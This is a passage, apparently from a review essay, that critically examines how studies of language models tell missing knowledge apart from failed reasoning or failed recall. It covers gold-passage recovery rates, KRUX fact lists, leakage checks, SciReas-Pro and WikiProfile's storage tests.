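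This split narrows the possible range of the recovery rate much more than the averages do. GPT-4o failed 67.7% of all questions from memory. These include the 27.8% that only the search solved and the 11% or more that GPT-4o never solved, and the gold passages helped with neither group. The recovery rate with the original gold prompt was therefore between 35% and about 43%. With written reasoning, the rate was at least 68%, so the true rate rose by about 25 points or more.

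Models also missed some questions with search that they had answered correctly from the gold passages. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of its questions only with search, but its net gain over the gold passages was 2.7 points, so it must have lost at least 11%, or about 130 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest such losses. Some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance, and only a rerun of the gold condition could show how many.

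Measured against answering from memory, the search had an average harm rate of 6.7%, with 14.1% for Mistral Large and 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Combining these harm rates with the accuracies gives exact recovery rates for the search of 70% for Mistral Large and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All eleven models failed on 73 questions when given the gold passages. With the search, all eleven failed on only 21 questions, so at least 52 of the 73 were answered correctly by at least one model. The gold passages for those questions may well have lacked something the models needed, although with eleven attempts at each question, some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses.

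### Wrong answers with every hop retrieved

Some errors remained after the search, and Astaraki and colleagues attribute most of them to reasoning. For 87.3% of the wrong answers, on average, the retrieved text contained the correct answer, but the model chose another substance, gave a vague paraphrase or confused several candidates. For 58.6% of the wrong answers, the model had retrieved the evidence for every hop but failed to combine it.

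Some of these are convincing. For one question, the model had to name the class of ligands that affects catalyst performance alongside a compound the question described indirectly. A retrieved passage named both classes, phosphorus compounds and N-heterocyclic carbenes. The model answered with phosphines, which the question had already described, instead of N-heterocyclic carbenes.

Others look more like disputes over wording. For one question about a uranium compound, the expected field of study is "uranium chemistry". The model answered "actinide chemistry", the broader field that includes it. Astaraki and colleagues count this as a failure to combine evidence, but the model had interpreted the passages well enough, and its answer was only less specific than the reference.

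The figure of 58.6% also depends on a loose definition of a retrieved hop. The language model that checked retrieval was told to count a hop as found if its key substance was named in a retrieved passage or in the searching model's own query. A passage can name formic acid without explaining that it can replace carbon monoxide. The searching model may therefore have lacked a necessary fact for some of the wrong answers "with every hop retrieved".

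The models also answered many questions correctly when the search had missed a hop, which suggests that not every hop was necessary. Among questions that the models had failed from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the search had found every hop and 49.2% when it had missed at least one. In one case the model never found the middle link, a helicene compound, but still correctly answered "a coordination polymer". The question asked for a type of compound "characterized by repeating coordination complexes", which almost defines a coordination polymer. Shortcuts like this inflate the scores in all three conditions.

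### Whether the order of evidence matters

If staged retrieval helps because the facts arrive in a good order, then order should matter in other experiments too, but the results are mixed. Most current language models process text from left to right, so they can't use later passages when processing earlier ones. Passages might therefore be easier to use in the order of the reasoning. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, rearranged the gold passages in MuSiQue questions. Order had a small and inconsistent effect in models that weren't specifically trained on the benchmark. After training on it, the effect was more consistent but still small. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, gained 1.4 points when the passages followed the reasoning and lost 2.4 when they were in reverse order.

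Other changes raised the score much more. With all 20 passages in the prompt, the same model scored 28.6% when it answered directly, 36.2% with a chain of thought and 58.1% after training on MuSiQue. Part of the gain from training may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style of answer.

Where passages sit in a long prompt can also matter more than their order. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly with both gold passages near the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each place, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two results.

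Canedo tested staged evidence more directly and found that it hurt performance. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 125 questions from Wikidata facts. Their average F1 was 0.520 when they received the correct facts one hop at a time, together with their answer to the previous hop. It was 0.578 when they received the same facts all at once with some distractors, and 0.604 when they received only the necessary facts all at once. Asking the models to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions of two to four hops, and changing the order of the facts made almost no difference.

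These results conflict with the chemistry study less than they seem to. Canedo's procedure fixed the steps in advance, so a model could not go back after a mistake at the first hop, whereas the chemistry models chose their own searches. Several of Canedo's models also reason before answering by default, so asking them to think step by step could add less. And the supplied facts contained the answer to only 16 of the 43 questions with three or more hops.

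A fair test of staging would give a model all the passages from its own search at once. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) did this for a different task, proposing scientific hypotheses. Papers that a model had found itself were not significantly better than a curated set when both were supplied in a single prompt. Actively searching for those papers beat receiving them all at once in 60% of comparisons. These results suggest that the search process matters more than the content it finds, though a model that searches over several turns also gets to write more.

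More reasoning isn't always better either. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on natural hazards and the Earth's systems, GPT-5.5 with a fixed, compressed set of evidence scored 43.2 without extra reasoning and 26.2 at high reasoning effort. Reasoning helped when it could lead to a new search or a corrected calculation. Diehl and Lim's method, which discards the earlier reasoning and answers afresh from the collected text, usually beat methods that kept it, so closely coupling search and reasoning can't be essential.

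### What "cannot reason" can mean

Mistral Large beat GPT-4o by 16 points with the gold passages and a short answer, but GPT-4o beat Mistral Large by nearly 7 points on the same questions with the search. A ranking of the two models' reasoning would therefore depend on which result was used.

A claim that a model cannot reason from some facts therefore has to specify how the model was asked to answer. GPT-4o often failed to combine the chemistry passages when it had to answer at once, but it often succeeded when it first wrote down the steps. The original gold condition supports only the first of these findings, since a wrong answer shows only that the model failed under the procedure used.

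Gold evidence is still a useful reference point because every model receives the same text and other researchers can repeat the test, but models can sometimes score higher with other text. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) treats gold passages as a theoretical upper bound, but its method of giving the model condensed notes instead of raw passages scored slightly higher on one set of academic texts, with an F1 of 0.290 against 0.278. Xia capped ONCU at 1 because retrieved text sometimes led to higher scores than the gold passages.

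The case for failed reasoning would be stronger if errors persisted whether the model answered directly, wrote out its reasoning or asked for the facts in its own order, and if people confirmed that the passages were sufficient. People did confirm this for the 6.51% of BrowseComp-Plus questions that GPT-4.1 still got wrong, but their check doesn't show whether those errors would persist with a different prompt or even on a second attempt.

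## Facts taken from a stronger model's reasoning

Many science benchmarks supply questions and answers but no gold passages. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) work around this by having another model, usually a stronger one, solve each question first. They extract the facts from its written reasoning and give them to a weaker model as a short list. They call the method KRUX (Knowledge and Reasoning Utilization Exams).

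A short list of facts is easier to use than a set of documents. But selecting the facts a question needs is part of solving it, and the stronger model has already done that part.

### From a reasoning trace to a list of facts

The procedure has four steps.

1. A source model answers the question and writes out its reasoning. The source can be DeepSeek-R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model, or the tested model itself, or a fine-tuned version of it.
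2. DeepSeek-R1 reads this reasoning and lists every distinct fact, definition or mechanism in it. It has to rewrite each as a general sentence without details from the question.
3. The researchers check samples to make sure that the facts are relevant, come from the reasoning and don't reveal the answer.
4. The tested model receives the facts, followed by the question.

One example is a question from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question describes a therapy in which a molecule called a Morpholino makes the cell skip a faulty section of a gene's RNA copy. It asks which of four things is not involved: a lariat (a loop of RNA that the cell cuts out), antisense, R-loops (RNA paired with DNA) or the polyA tail at the end of the RNA. R1's reasoning yielded nine facts. The first, "Morpholinos are antisense oligonucleotides that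 bind to complementary RNA sequences", rules out antisense as the answer.

Li, Liu and colleagues use a version of the usual interpretation. If supplying the facts raises the score, they conclude that the model had trouble retrieving knowledge, and they say errors that persist "point to reasoning limits".

### How much the facts helped

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, scored 35.3% and 28.1% on GPQA without added facts. Adding facts from their own reasoning made little difference (34.2% and 29.1%), but adding facts from R1's reasoning raised their scores to 47.2% and 43.6%.

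The study also tested versions of both models fine-tuned on R1's worked solutions in science and technology, in mathematics, or in both. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, when given its own facts and when given R1's. The MMLU-Pro scores are for a selection of 1,400 questions from seven subjects, and LabBench covers practical biology.

| | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts | LabBench, own facts | LabBench, R1's facts |
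|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2 | 47.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, science | 41.6 | 52.5 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 39.5 | 53.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen, both | 40.8 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama | 29.1 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 60.5 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| Llama, science | 39.0 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama, mathematics | 36.2 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 69.0 | 34.8 | 45.6 |
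| Llama, both | 39.4 | 54.7 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 36.6 | 48.7 |

The paper reports identical GPQA and LabBench scores for the fine-tuned models with their own facts and with no facts, so one of the two sets is probably mislabelled. This may not matter much, because in a separate table, the Qwen version trained on both subjects scores 40.6% on GPQA without facts, almost the same as the 40.8% in the duplicated scores.

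On GPQA and LabBench, each base model given R1's facts outscored all its fine-tuned versions without them by about four to eight points. (The paper's figure of at least 10% is a relative increase.) Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge is a critical bottleneck. But R1's reasoning is the source of help in both cases, through training in one and the prompt in the other, so the comparison doesn't clearly separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning.

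A cleaner comparison is between models that received the same R1 facts. On GPQA, the fine-tuned versions still led their base models by 5 to 7 points for Qwen and 10 to 11 for Llama. Since the facts supplied were the same, the lead must come from better use of them or from other knowledge. On LabBench, however, the mathematics version of Qwen did no better than the base model.

The averages bound the recovery rate only loosely. For the base Qwen on GPQA, it could be anywhere from 18% to 73%. Guessing also affects the scores, since random guesses among four options would score 25% and Llama scored 28.1% without R1's facts. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, Llama knew about 4% of the answers without the facts and 25% with them, so most of its right answers without the facts would have been lucky guesses.

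In their conference slides, Li, Liu and colleagues describe a way to account for lucky answers. They take the questions that a model answers correctly when given the facts, remove those it also gets right by chance, and test the rest with the facts in a new order. This makes the remaining recoveries more trustworthy, but the resulting score can't measure how often missing facts cause errors, because it only covers questions on which the facts had already worked.

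The persistent errors also cannot all be attributed to the weaker model's reasoning. R1 averaged only 64.2% on the study's wider collection of science questions, so some of its reasoning must have led to wrong answers. The procedure, as described, does not discard facts taken from those attempts. A model that still answers wrongly after reading them may have reasoned well from a faulty list of facts.

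### Facts that the model already knew

R1 is much larger than the tested models and probably knows many facts that they don't. The third experiment therefore took facts from the tested model's own mathematics version, which has almost the same knowledge. That version had no additional training in science, yet it did better than the base model on science questions.

Li, Liu and colleagues extracted facts from the mathematics versions' reasoning and had a language model turn each fact into a multiple-choice question with five to seven options. The base Qwen answered 72.3% of the questions about GPQA facts correctly, and its mathematics version answered 73.0%. The base Llama answered 70.9% correctly, and its mathematics version 68.9%. On the facts from MMLU-Pro, the two versions of each model scored within one point of each other.

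The researchers then gave these facts to the base models.

| | Base model with its own facts | Base model with the mathematics version's facts | Mathematics version with its own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 34.2 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 59.0 | 63.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.1 | 29.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 53.9 | 59.7 |

In three of the four cases, the facts closed slightly more than half of the gap between the base model and the mathematics version. In the fourth, Llama on GPQA, the gain of 0.6 points was smaller than the variation from reordering the facts. The gains on MMLU-Pro were much clearer.

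The mathematics versions had hardly any knowledge that the base models lacked, so Li, Liu and colleagues infer that training had made these versions better at recalling relevant facts that the base models also held. If so, a base model can answer correctly once the prompt supplies the facts because this identifies which of its stored facts are useful. Under the usual interpretation, its original failure would count as missing knowledge.

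The knowledge scores are averages, which weakens this conclusion. The base Qwen failed more than a quarter of the questions about GPQA facts, and the facts it didn't know could have been the ones that helped. A model may also recognise a fact among several options but be unable to produce it unprompted, and detecting this requires other tests.

### Choosing facts as part of the reasoning

As with the question about Humphrey's aunt, a model that knows every fact it needs still has to find the right ones. Suppose it knows 200 facts about a subject and a question requires three of them. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three facts from 200, but only ten from a supplied list of five. No model searches every combination, but the short list still rules out most of the wrong choices it could make.

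*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) studies LeanHammer, an automated theorem prover that builds proofs in the proof checker Lean from a library of established results. A separate component selects which results to try. When given the results that appeared in the human-written proof, LeanHammer proved 43.0% of the theorems, more than with any automatic selector. Because all the results were already in the library, this advantage comes entirely from better selection, not from added knowledge.

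True facts can lower a model's accuracy if they are chosen without regard to the problem. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), models attempted 40 problems with hints consisting of the one or two theorems that occurred most often in a training set. These hints tended to lower the accuracy of weaker models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. On one problem, o3-mini had started well with a substitution, but when given an unrelated theorem about means, it dropped that approach and tried to apply the theorem, which led to an incorrect proof.

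Well-chosen facts don't help every system either. *MathAdv* (2026) turned the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about relevant mathematics into hints for writing Lean proofs. The hints helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in formal proofs. The specialised models may not be used to hints in ordinary language, but under the rule used for KRUX, their failures with the hints would count as reasoning limits.

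A list of facts can also include steps for solving the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues print the facts extracted from the solution to a simple problem about doubling an amount and converting cups to gallons. One is ordinary factual knowledge, that a gallon is 16 cups. The others are that doubling means multiplying by two and that converting to a larger unit means dividing by the number of smaller units in it. Together they outline the solution. A second extractor, Qwen3, added a warning against giving the answer in the wrong unit.

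Other lists leave more for the model to work out. One question in the slides is why an AC motor needs a variable voltage when its supply frequency varies. The two facts shown are that the motor's speed depends on the frequency and that the motor works best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. The correct answer is that varying the voltage avoids saturation, the state in which the motor's iron core can't carry any more magnetic flux. Neither fact mentions saturation, and the second could lead a model to choose the option about efficiency.

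### Checks for leakage

Li, Liu and colleagues were aware that the facts might leak the answer, and they ran several checks.

First, they read the facts extracted from 300 sampled reasoning traces by three models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found no fact that referred to a particular option, such as "option B", or revealed the final answer. They also found that the facts matched the reasoning, with nothing added and nothing important left out. This makes it unlikely that many lists openly name the answer, but it doesn't address how much the selection of facts itself helps.

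The paper's examples suggest that the reviewers' standard for a leak was narrow. The answer to the Morpholino question is R-loops. R1's seventh fact is that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", the process that the therapy alters. Its ninth fact is a similar one about the polyA tail, so a model that relied on the list would have to choose between two options instead of four. One fact from the base Qwen's reasoning, that using a Morpholino to induce exon skipping does not involve R-loops, answers the question outright.

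The second check was to give each model the facts from its own reasoning. Its score hardly changed, which Li, Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the facts don't contain the answer. The result makes it unlikely that R1 adds its own knowledge while extracting the facts, and it shows that a list of on-topic sentences has little effect by itself. But the check can't detect leaked answers, because any answer leaked from a model's own reasoning is the one the model would have given anyway. Its score therefore stays the same however much the lists leak.

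For the third check, on MMLU-Pro, they mixed R1's facts for each question with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled them. They argue that if R1's facts mainly encoded steps towards one particular answer, the extra facts should have removed much of the gain. Across the eight models, the mixed facts gave an average gain of 5.6 points over the models' own facts, about two-thirds of the 8.5-point gain from the unmixed R1 facts.

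This shows the models don't need a perfectly clean list. However, the prompt still included the facts for the question itself, along with any answer or solution step they contained, and a model could often pick them out by their wording. The lost third might come from losing the narrow selection, or just from the distraction of a longer prompt. A stronger test would supply only the facts from the other five questions. Any gain that remained would have to come from general knowledge of the subject.

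The gain also depends on which model extracts the facts. With R1 always supplying the reasoning, the base Qwen gained 13.0 points on GPQA over its score with its own facts when DeepSeek-R1 was the extractor, 11.7 when Gemini 3 Flash was and 8.5 when Qwen3 was. All three gains are large enough to support the general finding, but the choice of extractor can account for about a third of the gain, so the figure doesn't reflect the tested model alone.

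Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that R1's facts may supply knowledge the model lacked, or may remind it of facts it has trouble retrieving, and that their first two experiments don't distinguish between these. They add that key facts from a strong model might make the problem easier by narrowing the search, whether or not the weaker model knew them. They therefore treat the gains as an upper bound that "may overestimate pure recall benefits". This reading is more careful than their original rule, under which any gain indicates a knowledge bottleneck.

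A further test would look at the questions that R1 got wrong. If a weaker model given R1's facts tended to choose the same wrong option as R1, and did so more often than without them, those facts would be passing on R1's conclusion.

### Stricter ways to supply the facts

Reasoning keeps most of its usefulness when the final answer is deleted. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Korean exam questions with the correct answers and had it write solutions. They then removed every explicit statement of the final answer from 150 solutions and asked GPT-5.4 the questions again. It answered 118 correctly from the question alone and all 150 when also given the remaining reasoning. The recovery rate was 100%, but the model had received nearly complete solutions, so the result does not show why it failed the other 32 without them.

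Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used tighter controls on simple factual questions. They extracted facts from the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash and removed any that linked the question to either the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen. For comparison, they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length. The model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. It answered correctly when the prompt listed the first nine kings, but not when the prompt contained filler. Average accuracy was also higher with the facts than with the filler, so neither a disclosed answer nor the extra text can explain the whole gain.

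These facts helped even though they came from the model's own reasoning, while the models' own facts in KRUX did not. This is probably because Gekhman and colleagues had switched the reasoning off, so the list restored information the model would otherwise have lacked, whereas the small models in KRUX could write out much the same reasoning again.

KLEAR goes further, because GPT-5.5 writes the supplied facts without seeing the test question. Kim and colleagues give it an existing exam question and have it list the rules and facts behind that question, including those behind the wrong options. They then generate new questions that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. In the easier of the new types, one rule applies and the tested model has to judge whether the case meets the rule's condition. In the harder type, two or more rules compete and the model has to decide which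 one governs the case.

Eight models answered 287 such questions, first without help, then with three of the facts, and finally with added statements about how the rules relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception. With the facts alone, seven of the eight models scored at least 83.3% on the easier type. On the harder type, scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, and the added statements raised them by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. Supplying both kinds of statement together would have made the whole gain look like the result of missing knowledge.

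Supplying three facts still involves some selection, because the typical list has eight. The benchmark also includes only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, had answered wrongly, so the sizes of the gains don't carry over to ordinary exam questions.

Kim and colleagues also report evidence against reading recovery as a sign of missing knowledge. They had GPT-5.4 classify the errors of Korean models on the original exam questions, then supplied the relevant knowledge to two of those models. Supplying it corrected 91.0% of the errors for one model and 84.7% for the other when the model had recalled a fact incorrectly. When the model had stated the right rule but misjudged its scope or an exception, the figures were 75.9% and 78.9%. The classifier may have mislabelled some errors, and a second attempt would have fixed others by chance. But if the labels are roughly right, most of the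 errors in applying a known rule also disappeared once the prompt contained the knowledge.

### SciReas-Pro and questions that need more reasoning

An alternative to supplying facts is to look for questions on which facts should make little difference. Li, Liu and colleagues built SciReas, a set of 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks, keeping only types of task that seemed to need both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Some of these questions are easy once a model recalls the right fact, so the researchers also made a smaller set, SciReas-Pro.

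Li, Liu and colleagues ran o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, on every question at low and at high reasoning effort. The high setting lets a model write much more before it answers, and it cost about eight times as much for o3-mini and six times as much for o4-mini. SciReas-Pro contains the 1,260 questions that at least one of the models got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Each model's weights are the same at both settings, so they argue that the difference must come from reasoning.

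The selection does pick out questions where reasoning effort matters. GPT-5 scored 3.0 points higher at high effort than at low effort on SciReas, and 12.2 points higher on SciReas-Pro. The researchers also read a sample of 80 low-effort failures and attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. About 93% of the questions contain numerical quantities, so the set mostly tests quantitative reasoning.

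A question can also enter SciReas-Pro by chance. If effort made no difference and each model had a 50% chance of answering the question correctly on any run, each model would fail at low effort and succeed at high effort 25% of the time. The probability that at least one of two independent models did so would be 1 − (3/4)², or 44%. Repeating the runs at both effort settings would remove many such questions.

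More fundamentally, a model can't access its stored knowledge equally well at both effort settings. The third KRUX experiment suggests that training in reasoning helps a model recall relevant facts, and Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning improved answers even to questions about a single fact. A model that needs high effort to answer a question may therefore need it to recall the facts.

KRUX could help test whether SciReas-Pro questions mainly require reasoning, but Li, Liu and colleagues report its results only for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and LabBench. If supplying facts improved low-effort scores on SciReas-Pro only a little, that would support the claim. A large improvement would be harder to interpret, because the models might have failed to recall the facts, or the list of facts might have included some of the reasoning.

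## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Li, Liu and colleagues found with KRUX that when supplying a fact corrects a model's answer, the correction doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or only failed to recall it. For example, a model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club might name a band other than Oasis, the correct answer. It would probably correct itself after reading about Oasis's early shows, whether or not it had learned about them in training. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to test what the model can do when given less than the fact itself.

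### Testing what a model has stored

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for stored facts without looking inside the weights. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

To test whether a model has stored this fact, they give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just after "along with bassist", and have it continue. In a second version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question asking for the bassist's name. The model passes if it gets either version right. They turn reasoning off in both, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts.

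To test whether the model *knows* the fact, they ask it four questions without the article. In two of them, they ask for the bassist in different wordings. In the other two, they reverse the fact and ask which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again. The model has to get all four right, and it is tested both with reasoning off and with reasoning on. It answers each question eight times and passes that question if more than half of the gradable answers are correct, which removes much of the luck in a single attempt. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

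Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Stored? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
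| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They had stored but could not directly recall 26–34% of all the facts, and they still could not recall 11–12% with reasoning.

Suppose an experimenter gave a model the relevant passage for every fact it could not recall without reasoning. The model would probably then answer most of the questions correctly, since each needs only one fact, and the usual interpretation would be that it had lacked the knowledge in every case. By the storage test, that would be wrong for 93% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, 88% of GPT-5's and 63% of Gemma 3 27B's, but only 14% of those of Gemma 3 1B, which had stored very little. The usual interpretation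 therefore becomes less reliable as models improve, at least for facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. It is still reliable for a company's private records or last week's news, which a model can't have stored.

### Whether the original context gives the answer away

The storage test supplies about 100 words of context, and a model might guess the answer from those words. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed this way by having Gemini 2.5 Pro choose answers that the preceding text does not make obvious. For example, they told it not to choose "South Africa" after a statement that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, because anyone can fill that in without knowing about Airlink. Further checks of the same kind rejected nearly two-thirds of the 33,709 candidates. They later dropped facts whose questions had more than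 one possible answer.

The small models' results are also somewhat reassuring. Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test on only 14% of the facts, so fluent English and the article's opening are not enough to pass it. But small models are also worse at guessing, and GPT-5 may well make an educated guess where Gemma can't. The strongest models' storage rates stayed nearly as high when the pass mark was raised from half of the answers to 99%, which rules out lucky guesses but not educated ones.

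The most direct control would be to run the same test on facts the models cannot have seen, such as events after their training ended. Any successes there would be guesses. Calderon and colleagues don't report such a test, but for the strongest models only an extreme result would change the conclusion. Suppose GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it had not stored. Its pass rate of 95% would then mean it had stored about 91%, and at least three-quarters of its failures without reasoning would still involve stored facts. The same guessing rate would lower the estimated share of facts stored by Gemma 3 27B from 76% to 53%.

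### A loose test and a strict one

The measured gap between storage and recall depends partly on how each is defined. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four of the others. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, it would pass the storage test on 99% of facts and the knowledge test on only 66%, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real results for one fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. Calderon and colleagues chose the different thresholds deliberately, because they consider one success enough to show storage but expect a model that knows a fact to answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes.

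The two direct questions ask about the fact in the ordinary direction and have the same answer as the storage test. GPT-5 got both right for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so it missed about 17%, roughly half of the 35% it missed under the full rule. Wording made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, so most of the remaining failures come from the reversed questions.

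The results for rare facts need the same caution. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have usually stored rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

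A loose test and a strict one could produce this pattern alone. If each question had a 95% chance of success for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, the pass rates would be 99.8% and 97.8% on the storage test, but 81% and 52% on the knowledge test. So the wider gap in recall isn't good evidence of a separate problem with recall. The 94.5% is more informative, because it means few of the rare facts were missing altogether. In a recovery test on obscure Wikipedia facts, supplying the facts would mostly repair failures of recall, even though obscure facts seem likely to be missing.

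### Reversed questions

All but one of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked the direct question and 74% when asked the reversed one. Earlier researchers had named this weakness the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. Many took it to mean that training stores the link in only one direction.

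Calderon and colleagues use the multiple-choice results to argue against this. Given four options, nine of the models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They reason that a model that can pick the right answer must have stored the link in both directions and merely failed to recall it in one.

Answering a reversed question correctly in multiple-choice form is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it looks. One WikiProfile question asks where the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered (the 18th Rome Film Festival), and the reversed question asks which film by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. A model given the title as one of four options can go from the film to the festival, the direction it learned, and check whether the two match. Its success shows that it has stored the fact somewhere, but not that it has a link from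 the festival back to the film.

In the recovery test, a passage stating that the film premiered in Rome would let the model answer the reversed question correctly. The experimenter would then record missing knowledge, even though the model could have stated the fact if asked the other way round.

### Reasoning as a way to recall

Each WikiProfile question depends on a single fact, so there is nothing to combine, yet models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they had not stored. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones.

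More varied guessing can't explain this effect in the models trained to reason, because their repeated answers became more consistently correct. It may explain part of the effect in the smaller Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues simply asked for a chain of thought. When asked for one, those models more often got at least one of eight answers right but less often got nearly all of them right.

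Gekhman and colleagues, who ran the kings of Nepal experiment described earlier, studied how reasoning has this effect. They tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same, on two sets of 1,000 questions. All the questions in EntityQuestions and about 90% of those in SimpleQA-Verified are one-fact questions. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once, even when it had 100 attempts at each. In some cases it nearly doubled that share, so it brought out answers that the model almost never gave without it. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, though there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

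Part of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on what the reasoning said. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified, and 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The filler therefore provided most of the single-attempt gain. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for more computation before answering. Adding filler stopped helping after a point, and on SimpleQA-Verified accuracy fell once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

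Repeating "Let me think" can't supply a missing fact, so the improvement it produced is the clearest evidence in either study that some wrong answers are recall failures. By the lower-bound formula, this filler recovered at least 7% of what the model had missed on SimpleQA-Verified and at least 18% on EntityQuestions.

Over many attempts, however, filler helped less than real reasoning, and the facts in the reasoning accounted for much of the difference. With reasoning off, the short lists of facts described earlier produced most of the gain in the share of questions answered correctly at least once. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full reasoning with the list worked just as well and took far less computation. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

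A supplied passage may therefore correct a model's answer through facts that are only related to that answer. The paragraph about Humphrey's mother might help a model recall stored facts about her family, as well as supply facts it lacks. To find out which happened, an experimenter would have to remove the sentence that names the sister and see whether the rest of the paragraph still helps.

Reasoning is an imperfect test of recall, though, because a stored fact that it fails to bring out once may still be recallable. A model can also write down false facts as it reasons. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to more false facts, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge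 Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models don't do their best reasoning for recall unless prompted, and that further training can improve it.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

People who have a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. In English, this token averaged three or four characters. They excluded questions with single-token answers because the cue would reveal the whole answer.

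On three sets of English trivia questions, this cue repaired between 22% and 49% of each model's wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave fewer wrong answers than Llama 3.1 8B (3,058 versus 4,628), but the cue repaired nearly the same share of them (46.7% versus 46.3%). The harm rates were only 4.2% for the 70B model and 5.5% for the 8B model.

Sok and colleagues then checked which of these errors the models could also correct by reasoning. They had each model reason through each question 16 times and counted the error as recoverable if at least one answer was right.

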